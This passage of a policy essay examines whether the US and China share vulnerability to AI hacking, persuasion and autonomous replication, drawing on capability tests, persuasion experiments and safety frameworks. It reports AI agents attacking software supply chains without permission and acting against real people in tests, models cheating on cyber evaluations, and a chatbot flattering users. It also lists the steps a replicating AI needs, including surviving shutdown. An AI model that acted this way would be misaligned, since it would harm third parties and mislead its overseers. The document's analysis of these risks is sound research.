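A third way for rivals to reduce their mutual vulnerability is to run different systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. China largely escaped because few of its organisations used CrowdStrike's product. The failure was accidental, but a well-aimed attack could be just as selective. The Chinese government has reportedly told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. That change would make it safer for China and the United States to attack each other. But the separation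 will be incomplete, because Chinese operating systems such as Kylin are built on Linux and inherit its flaws.

### What the capability tests have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests how well frontier models can hack. In 2023 the best models could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience. AISI found that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience.

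AISI's main suite has 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on the expert-level tasks:

| Model | Developer | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
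| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

AISI published its results for the top two models within about a month of each other in spring 2026, so neither company had a large lead for long.

A second measure is the length of task that a model can complete by itself, based on how long human experts need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The figures refer to tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, with a limit on how much text they may process, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.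 AISI does not know whether the latest jump is the start of a faster trend, and says the newest models are beginning to exceed what the tests can measure.

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out every step of a long attack. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one. The ranges lack some of the security of a real network, so success in one does not mean a model could break into a well-defended bank.

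The scores may be too low or too high. AISI found that models score higher when allowed more computing power, so tests with a tight limit understate what a well-funded attacker could do. It also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which could make them look more capable than they are.

Other tests show how soon rivals and third parties can catch up. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models. AISI also reported that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that the best closed models can handle tasks roughly two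 to three times as long as those open models can. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

If they do match it, a developer that restricts its own model gives everyone else only months of extra time. This seriously weakens any plan that relies on one company or country holding back. Defenders can still use those months to repair flaws permanently.

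There is less evidence about how much a developer should fear its own hacking agents (*s*), but it grew in 2026. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. During one of AISI's routine cyber tests, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. AI developers, like other software companies, install a lot of other people's code, so an agent that attacks supply chains could plausibly harm its own developer.

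### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Anthropic then set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations strengthen their systems against the attacks that Mythos had made possible. By mid-July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request for access from a Chinese think tank.

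On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government sent Anthropic an export-control order restricting foreign access to both Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5, but in mid-July it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, excluding even organisations in allied countries.

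Anthropic showed restraint on release in April. This was parallel restraint, because Anthropic did not ask Chinese developers for anything in return. A public release would have helped criminals attack software that almost everyone uses, including Anthropic's customers. But the company had already built the model, went on to build a stronger one, and released a restricted version to the public after two months.

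The export-control order is much weaker evidence of shared danger. Keeping a model away from foreigners reduces the risk that they will misuse it, but it also stops them from using it to repair their networks. A government worried mainly about shared flaws would have wanted as many flaws as possible repaired, in any country.

Chinese officials at first thought the claims about Mythos were American hype, or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that they came to worry that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gave China a real incentive to support an agreement on misuse, escalation and crisis communication, which became one of the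 subjects of that year's government talks. But China also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so Lee expects it to pursue regulation and faster development at the same time.

Lee describes fear of a rival's system (*r* in the payoff model) and fear of lacking an equivalent one (*l*). Neither fear gives a country a reason to hold back alone. Nothing in the account suggests that Chinese officials feared what a Chinese equivalent of Mythos would do to China.

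Americans had reasons to fear a Chinese equivalent too. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to run a largely autonomous espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Several of the intrusions succeeded. In May 2026 Axios reported that the US National Security Agency, which conducts much of America's espionage, was testing Mythos. Chinese officials could not tell whether the agency wanted it for defence or attack, and it may well have wanted it for both.

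The Mythos case mostly shows a temporary defensive advantage for the American side. China shared some of the benefits, because repairs to widely used software eventually reach Chinese users, but software used only in China gets no such help. The advantage lasts until Chinese developers have a comparable model, although the repairs that American organisations make before then will remain in place.

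Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, proposed that Washington at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models. This could serve American interests, because hackers can use a badly protected Chinese network to reach other countries, and Chinese factories and ports supply American companies. But better-protected Chinese networks would be harder for American spies to enter, and the United States has accused China of systematically copying American models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Triolo's own description of Chinese access as "politically radioactive" in Washington and want to keep the subject out of the talks altogether.

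### Attacks on encryption that everyone uses

A shared danger is harder to escape when it lies in encryption, because billions of devices rely on the same few mathematical methods. Fixing a flaw in the mathematics takes years, because everyone has to move to a different method rather than install a small patch.

Large quantum computers, which do not yet exist, could break much of the encryption now in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published "post-quantum" standards meant to resist them. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To run faster, both use lattices with extra algebraic structure.

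On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal version of Claude. One proves that a quantum computer could attack some structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, meaning that the running time grows much more slowly than exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic had shown the results to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), found that the attack takes far more computation than older ones when applied to the actual standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level. The concern is that somebody will improve the attack. About 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large American network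 company, already relies on ML-KEM, one of the lattice-based standards.

China may be less exposed to this attack than the United States. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *China Forecasts National Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years*, Chinese researchers have concentrated on lattices without the extra structure. These are less efficient, but the new attack does not affect them. CIRG considers Anthropic's other papers meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. An American company has thus found a possible weakness in the American standards and strengthened the case for the approach Chinese researchers prefer.

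China has not yet chosen its new standards, however. In March 2026 Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that a leading expert thought it would probably do so within three years. Until then it will depend on older methods. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to the Next Generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program* lists five Chinese algorithms in current use: SM2, SM3, SM4, SM9 and ZUC. These differ from the usual Western algorithms, but SM2 relies on elliptic curves, as many Western systems do, and a large quantum computer could break both SM2 and those systems.

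A second discovery that week was kept more secret. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. The NSA sounds more alarmed in The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Both descriptions can be true if the attack is real but difficult to carry out.

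Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that this discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice results. The centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security". *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) cites press reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had made unpublished discoveries that led to the warning.

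This gave the US government an advantage over anyone who did not know the details. It could protect its own networks first and, in principle, use the discovery to attack others. But it warned the public that a weakness existed, which also encouraged foreign governments to strengthen their encryption. The most likely reason is that American networks needed the upgrade too, and officials could not persuade thousands of companies to hurry without giving them some explanation.

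They also could not count on keeping the discovery to themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had broken test keys for HAWK, a candidate for a new NIST standard, in a few hours on one server. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) recounts that another team, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6, independently attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method. Nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, so the discoveries did no harm, but they suggest that a secret weakness in widely used encryption might not stay secret for long.

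Chinese models can do similar work. China published 119 proposals for its own encryption standards in September 2026 and invited researchers worldwide to test them. A team from universities in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings in the first two months. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese AI models helped to find 63 of these, including 25 critical ones. A model from the Chinese company Z.AI contributed to 56 of the 63. The proposed systems were experimental, which made them easier targets than established ones, but the results make it unlikely that American developers will be the only ones to find such flaws.

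Messages that a rival has already recorded are a particularly symmetrical danger. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they have the means. Changing encryption methods would not protect the data they already hold. If the United States and China have both stored large amounts of each other's traffic, a breakthrough by either could expose decades of the other's secrets.

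Even so, nobody responded by proposing that AI companies stop looking for weaknesses. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to them. CIRG welcomed such research, provided that companies disclose it responsibly, and recommended combining methods that rest on different mathematics. Each country wants to learn of a weakness before its rival does, so the shared danger leads to faster defence and more research. The companies showed restraint in what they published, withholding the details of the more urgent discoveries.

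### Stolen tools and attacks that spread

Hacking tools have sometimes harmed the countries that made them. The NSA found a flaw in Windows and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. According to the *Washington Post*, the agency used the tool for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it.

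On 12 May 2017 hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and displayed a demand for payment. The American government later blamed North Korea. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and forced them to cancel thousands of appointments. It also hit FedEx in the United States, Russia's interior ministry, and universities and petrol stations in China.

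A single theft therefore produced all three kinds of exposure. The United States suffered from its own tool, Russia and China suffered from a rival's tool even though that rival had not attacked them, and the attacker was a smaller state that might not have found the flaw itself.

A state may lose control of a hacking tool by using it, as well as through theft. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an American attack.

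The White House responded in November 2017 by publishing the criteria officials use to decide whether to disclose a flaw. It did not promise to disclose every flaw, and American agencies continued to hack foreign networks.

Russia's experience was similar. On 27 June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies, partly by using EternalBlue. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. Victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug company Merck, as well as two large Russian companies, the oil producer Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Rosneft said it had switched to a backup system and that its oil production had continued.

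The harm to Russia was probably small compared with the harm to everyone else, and the officers who launched the attack did not bear it themselves. Russian military intelligence went on to disrupt the opening of the Winter Olympics in February 2018, according to American prosecutors, who charged six officers over both attacks.

There is some evidence that Russia became more careful. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that Russia had confined its data-destroying programs to particular networks inside Ukraine, unlike in 2017. Russia may have feared that an attack would rebound on it again, but it may instead have been deterred by the risk of provoking NATO. Russia was not always careful, either. In February 2022 its attack on Viasat, an American satellite company that served the Ukrainian army, cut off the remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

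As with nuclear tests, the attacker seems to have kept the capability but changed how it used it. AI agents might make this kind of caution harder to maintain, because an agent that chooses its own targets is less predictable than a program written for one network.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial espionage

In September 2015 the United States and China agreed to limit hacking. Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime.

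The promise banned hacking for one purpose but did not restrict methods, and spying on governments and armies remained acceptable. Earlier that year, the United States had discovered that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen the personnel records of more than 21 million people from a federal agency. That theft would not have broken the agreement, because it was ordinary espionage.

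The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that active intrusions by 72 groups it believed were based in China had fallen from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. Most of the known victims were American.

But the decline began in mid-2014, about a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter control. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. On this account, the agreement confirmed a change that was already under way.

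Some of the fall may also have reflected missed intrusions. FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, and China moved much of its hacking from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more skilled and harder to detect. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to hack seven American technology and drug companies within three weeks of the agreement, starting the day after it was announced.

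By 2018 the American government thought that China was breaking its promise. In November Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, but that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. In December prosecutors charged two men with working for the Ministry of State Security in a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. The campaign allegedly began before the agreement and continued after it. Relations had also deteriorated as the two countries imposed tariffs on each other, so China had less to gain by complying.

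The agreement probably reduced commercial theft for a year or two, or at least helped to keep it down, but the evidence is too mixed to say by how much. Shared vulnerability is not a convincing explanation, because American companies had far more trade secrets that Chinese companies wanted than the reverse. The United States already said that it did not steal secrets for its companies, so it gave up little. China seems to have agreed mainly to avoid sanctions and embarrassment.

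Since then, both countries have kept hacking each other for other purposes. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* describes strong evidence that Chinese hackers have been inside American energy, water and communications networks since at least 2023. The hackers have not caused any outages, but they could be preparing for a war. In a separate campaign called Salt Typhoon, hackers linked to Beijing may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American. After meeting Xi in May 2026, President Trump told reporters that they had discussed American attacks on China as well, and added, "what they do, we do too."

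The American government has also been less willing to use the kind of pressure that preceded the 2015 agreement. In December 2025 it paused plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon because officials feared damaging a trade deal with China.

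## Persuasion: experiments on human subjects

Persuasive chatbots could sway their makers' own side as well as rivals. Researchers can measure their effect fairly directly. They ask people for their opinion on an issue, then randomly assign some to a chatbot that argues one side and the rest to a chat about something harmless. Afterward they ask again and take the difference between the groups as the persuasive effect.

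### How far chatbots move opinion

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. It found that a conversation with a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

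Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Training with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Knowing personal details about the user added less than half a point. Telling models to use facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The more checkable claims a model made, the more it persuaded, though the claims also became less accurate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a model using every technique at once moved opinion by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed.

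David Rand and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in a *Nature* study published in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly matched each with a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. The Star's *Studies* (2025) quotes Rand as saying roughly one in ten respondents there switched their vote when asked how they would vote that day. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

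### Chatbots against paid human persuaders

Early comparisons suggested that chatbots were about as persuasive as people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), 5,198 participants either talked to a chatbot about immigration or watched a video of a teacher, which had been effective in earlier research. The two were equally persuasive immediately and five weeks later. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the existing studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans.

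Newer models tested in live conversation have done better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with increasingly skilled people, with cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of them. The table gives each group's effect relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
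|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

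The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. Normally it answered with 294 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had linked an earlier model's advantage partly to emphatic wording. But in the contest with the debaters, the AI used fewer emphatic words than they did, so the amount of information better explains its lead.

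Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14,779 British adults, who could sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbot versions that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. Chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but got signatures mainly from people who already did. A study that measures only opinions could therefore miss much of what a campaign or a foreign government would want from a chatbot.

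All of these effects fade. After a month, about a third of the effect in the *Nature* study remained, as did 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the contests with human persuaders a median of ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

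### What a few points mean outside a survey

An average shift of ten points could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten completely reversed their view. In the contests with human persuaders, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

The effect on an election also depends on how many voters have such a conversation and how long it influences them. About six million people voted in Florida in the 2000 presidential election, and George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes. Suppose one voter in 50 had talked to a chatbot that argued for the candidate they opposed. If one in ten of them switched, as in Canada and Poland, 12,000 votes would have changed. If only 14 per cent of those switches lasted until polling day, about 1,700 would remain, still enough to change the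 result. Most elections are not close enough for an effect of this size to matter. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

Paid surveys may exaggerate the danger because participants sit through a political argument that few would seek out. In the *Nature* study, they also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. But surveys could also understate the danger because they test one attempt by an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a familiar assistant could influence somebody every day for months.

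Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested which of these matters more. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used a normal chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

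The single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), while eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved it by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 21 percentage points and about 1 percentage point, respectively.

Part of the reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw it mention the subject, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Passing remarks also seem to persuade people only weakly. Users whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

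This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, and it makes the survey results look much less alarming. But it covers only one issue and one method. Velez and colleagues changed the chatbot's instructions but did not train it to persuade, and they measured opinions, not actions. Also, people who deliberately ask a chatbot how to vote are in a situation more like that of the survey participants. Such requests are rare so far, making up about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude in a week of September 2026.

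### Whether rivals are equally exposed

Open societies let foreign messages in, and Americans can freely download Chinese models. Knowing where a model comes from may not protect them from being persuaded by it. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate a chatbot called either DiscoveryAI, supposedly American, or ZhengheAI, supposedly Chinese. Both were GPT-4o. Before the debate, people trusted the "Chinese" chatbot's intentions less than the "American" one's, but it changed their minds just as much. People might be more guarded if a Chinese chatbot argued about Taiwan than they were on the study's topics, government surveillance and social media.

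China controls its channels much more tightly. Rules in effect since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state. Companies must register their services before launch. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, counts 611 services and 306 apps registered by November 2025. It also cites research in which Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60 per cent of politically sensitive questions, compared with at most 3 per cent for Western models. The controls also apply abroad. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, from accounts set to New York, in which their answers in Chinese closely followed the official line.

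A foreign message is therefore less likely to get through in China than in the United States, but exposure also depends on how much harm the message does. Persuasion that would make an American president lose an election could threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, and the Party acts as if it believes this. In 2013 an internal directive known as Document No. 9 told officials to resist the spread of constitutional democracy, Western ideas of journalism and other foreign values.

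The United States faces the likelier harm, but its institutions are built to survive it. China's leaders face a less likely harm that they fear more. The two countries could be similarly exposed overall, but nobody has measured either harm. Even if their exposure is similar, the two governments want different remedies. In 2011 China and Russia proposed a United Nations code of conduct under which states would curb information that undermines other countries' political stability. Western governments saw it as a licence for censorship. China can also protect itself by blocking foreign chatbots, so it needs American restraint less than the United States needs Chinese restraint.

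Experiments on Chinese participants provide little evidence about political persuasion. In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot based on DeepSeek. The participants' average attitude rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. Every participant talked to the chatbot, so part of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. Also, 94 per cent of the sample had some college education. Still, the subject is contentious in China, where some people believe that modified crops are an American plot, and the result gives no reason to think that Chinese users are immune to persuasion.

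Chinese censorship can also influence American models without anyone attacking them. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. This is probably because they learned Chinese partly from text that the state had written or censored.

### What states have done with it

Governments already use AI in influence operations, but the evidence that they do so is much stronger than the evidence that it works. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down accounts belonging to five covert campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The campaigns had used its models to write comments and articles, translate text and debug code. OpenAI found no sign that its models had helped them reach a meaningfully larger audience.

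AI makes propaganda easier to produce. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website linked to a Russian campaign that began using an OpenAI model in 2023 to rewrite news articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them as persuasive as the earlier ones.

Later campaigns have been more ambitious. In August 2025 two researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that they said had used AI to run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress, although the documents did not show a campaign aimed at Americans. GoLaxy denied the allegations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert operations now use AI to hold conversations with the public, the method that worked best in their trials.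 No public study has measured how many people's minds any of these operations changed.

Chinese restraint at home is therefore compatible with persuasion abroad. The content rules limit what chatbots may tell Chinese citizens because the Party fears what the chatbots might say. The rules give the Party no reason to stop a Chinese company from using the same technology on foreigners.

### The danger from one's own chatbot

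The clearest harm to a developer's own side is to its users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of unhealthy emotional attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people respectively. The figures do not show how many of them would have been ill or lonely anyway. In a four-week study of 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they had chosen how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first.

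OpenAI has sometimes acted on this danger. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. In August it replaced GPT-4o, but so many subscribers complained that it quickly brought the model back. Although an unbearable chatbot drives customers away, a firm may gain customers when users become attached to its chatbot. The Chinese government is less inclined to leave this to companies, and in December 2025 it proposed rules that would require providers of human-like chatbots to warn users against excessive use and intervene when they showed signs of addiction.

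The danger to officials and staff is still conjecture. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, but nobody has shown that a model's advice changed a government's policy against that government's interests. Nor has anyone shown that a model could persuade its developer's staff to overlook its faults, which is the possibility most relevant to loss of control. Experiments on the general public hint that knowledge may help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0.

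Researchers have measured the effect on a state's own voters much more thoroughly, since most of the trials tested American models on Americans or Britons. They have not observed a developer swinging an election in its own country. The closest thing to an attempt came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed immediately, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A government might also welcome a model that favoured it, even if the model harmed voters.

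### Why developers have little reason to hold back

In the payoff model, a developer's exposure to its own persuasive system (*s*) seems small, because most of the harm falls on users and the public. The developer would also lose a lot by giving up the capability, because people value an assistant that quickly finds relevant facts and explains them clearly, and the same skills make it persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down and shortened its answers, the people talking to it rated its arguments almost 12 points lower out of 100, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by about the same amount. A developer that made its chatbot less persuasive in this way would be selling a worse product.

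Persuasiveness may be a by-product of general ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and Velez and colleagues cite it as evidence that Anthropic's models tend to be the most persuasive. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about safety, so it is unlikely to have set out to build the most persuasive models.

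One company's restraint would also do little to protect the public from others. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger version of GPT-4o. Campaigners or criminals could do something similar without a frontier developer's help.

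Developers have a commercial reason not to manipulate users secretly. In the eight-week trial, users of the quietly persuasive chatbot were more likely to think it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it measurably less. This gives a firm some reason for parallel restraint in using persuasion, but no reason to avoid building persuasive models.

### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

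The leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical and promised not to release a model that still scored above medium after safeguards. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as medium, based on its writing.

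OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the earlier version in April, does not include persuasion among its three tracked categories. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. To be tracked, a risk must now threaten severe harm that is sudden or irreversible, and persuasion usually works gradually. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

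According to Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe said OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a different change in the new framework, which no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose). That change matters for persuasion too, because in the British experiments later training could make much more difference to persuasiveness than a model's size.

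OpenAI's decision is defensible if the framework is only for sudden catastrophes, and the small effects in the eight-week trial support it. But the decision removed the only commitment that could have kept OpenAI from releasing a model that was too persuasive. Anthropic had never made such a commitment. Its 2024 policy acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include.

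Other frameworks have since moved in the opposite direction. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. In September Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The European code lets each company define acceptable risk, so developers still largely decide how persuasive a model may be.

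## Autonomous replication: laboratory tests

Autonomous replication, which Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 listed among the red lines for AI, fits the idea of mutual vulnerability better than hacking or persuasion does. A system that copies itself from computer to computer and answers to nobody endangers its maker along with everyone else. To spread in this way, it has to do five things:

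- obtain computing power, by renting or breaking into a machine with suitable chips
- copy the model's weights (its trained parameters), which can fill more than 100 gigabytes
- start the copy, which means installing software and getting the model to run and act
- pay for the machine, unless it is using one without permission
- survive attempts to shut it down

Researchers have concentrated on testing whether a model can copy its weights and start the copy. They have tested the other steps mostly in simplified form, and none of the main tests has required a copy to support itself for months while people tried to remove it.

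### The Fudan experiments

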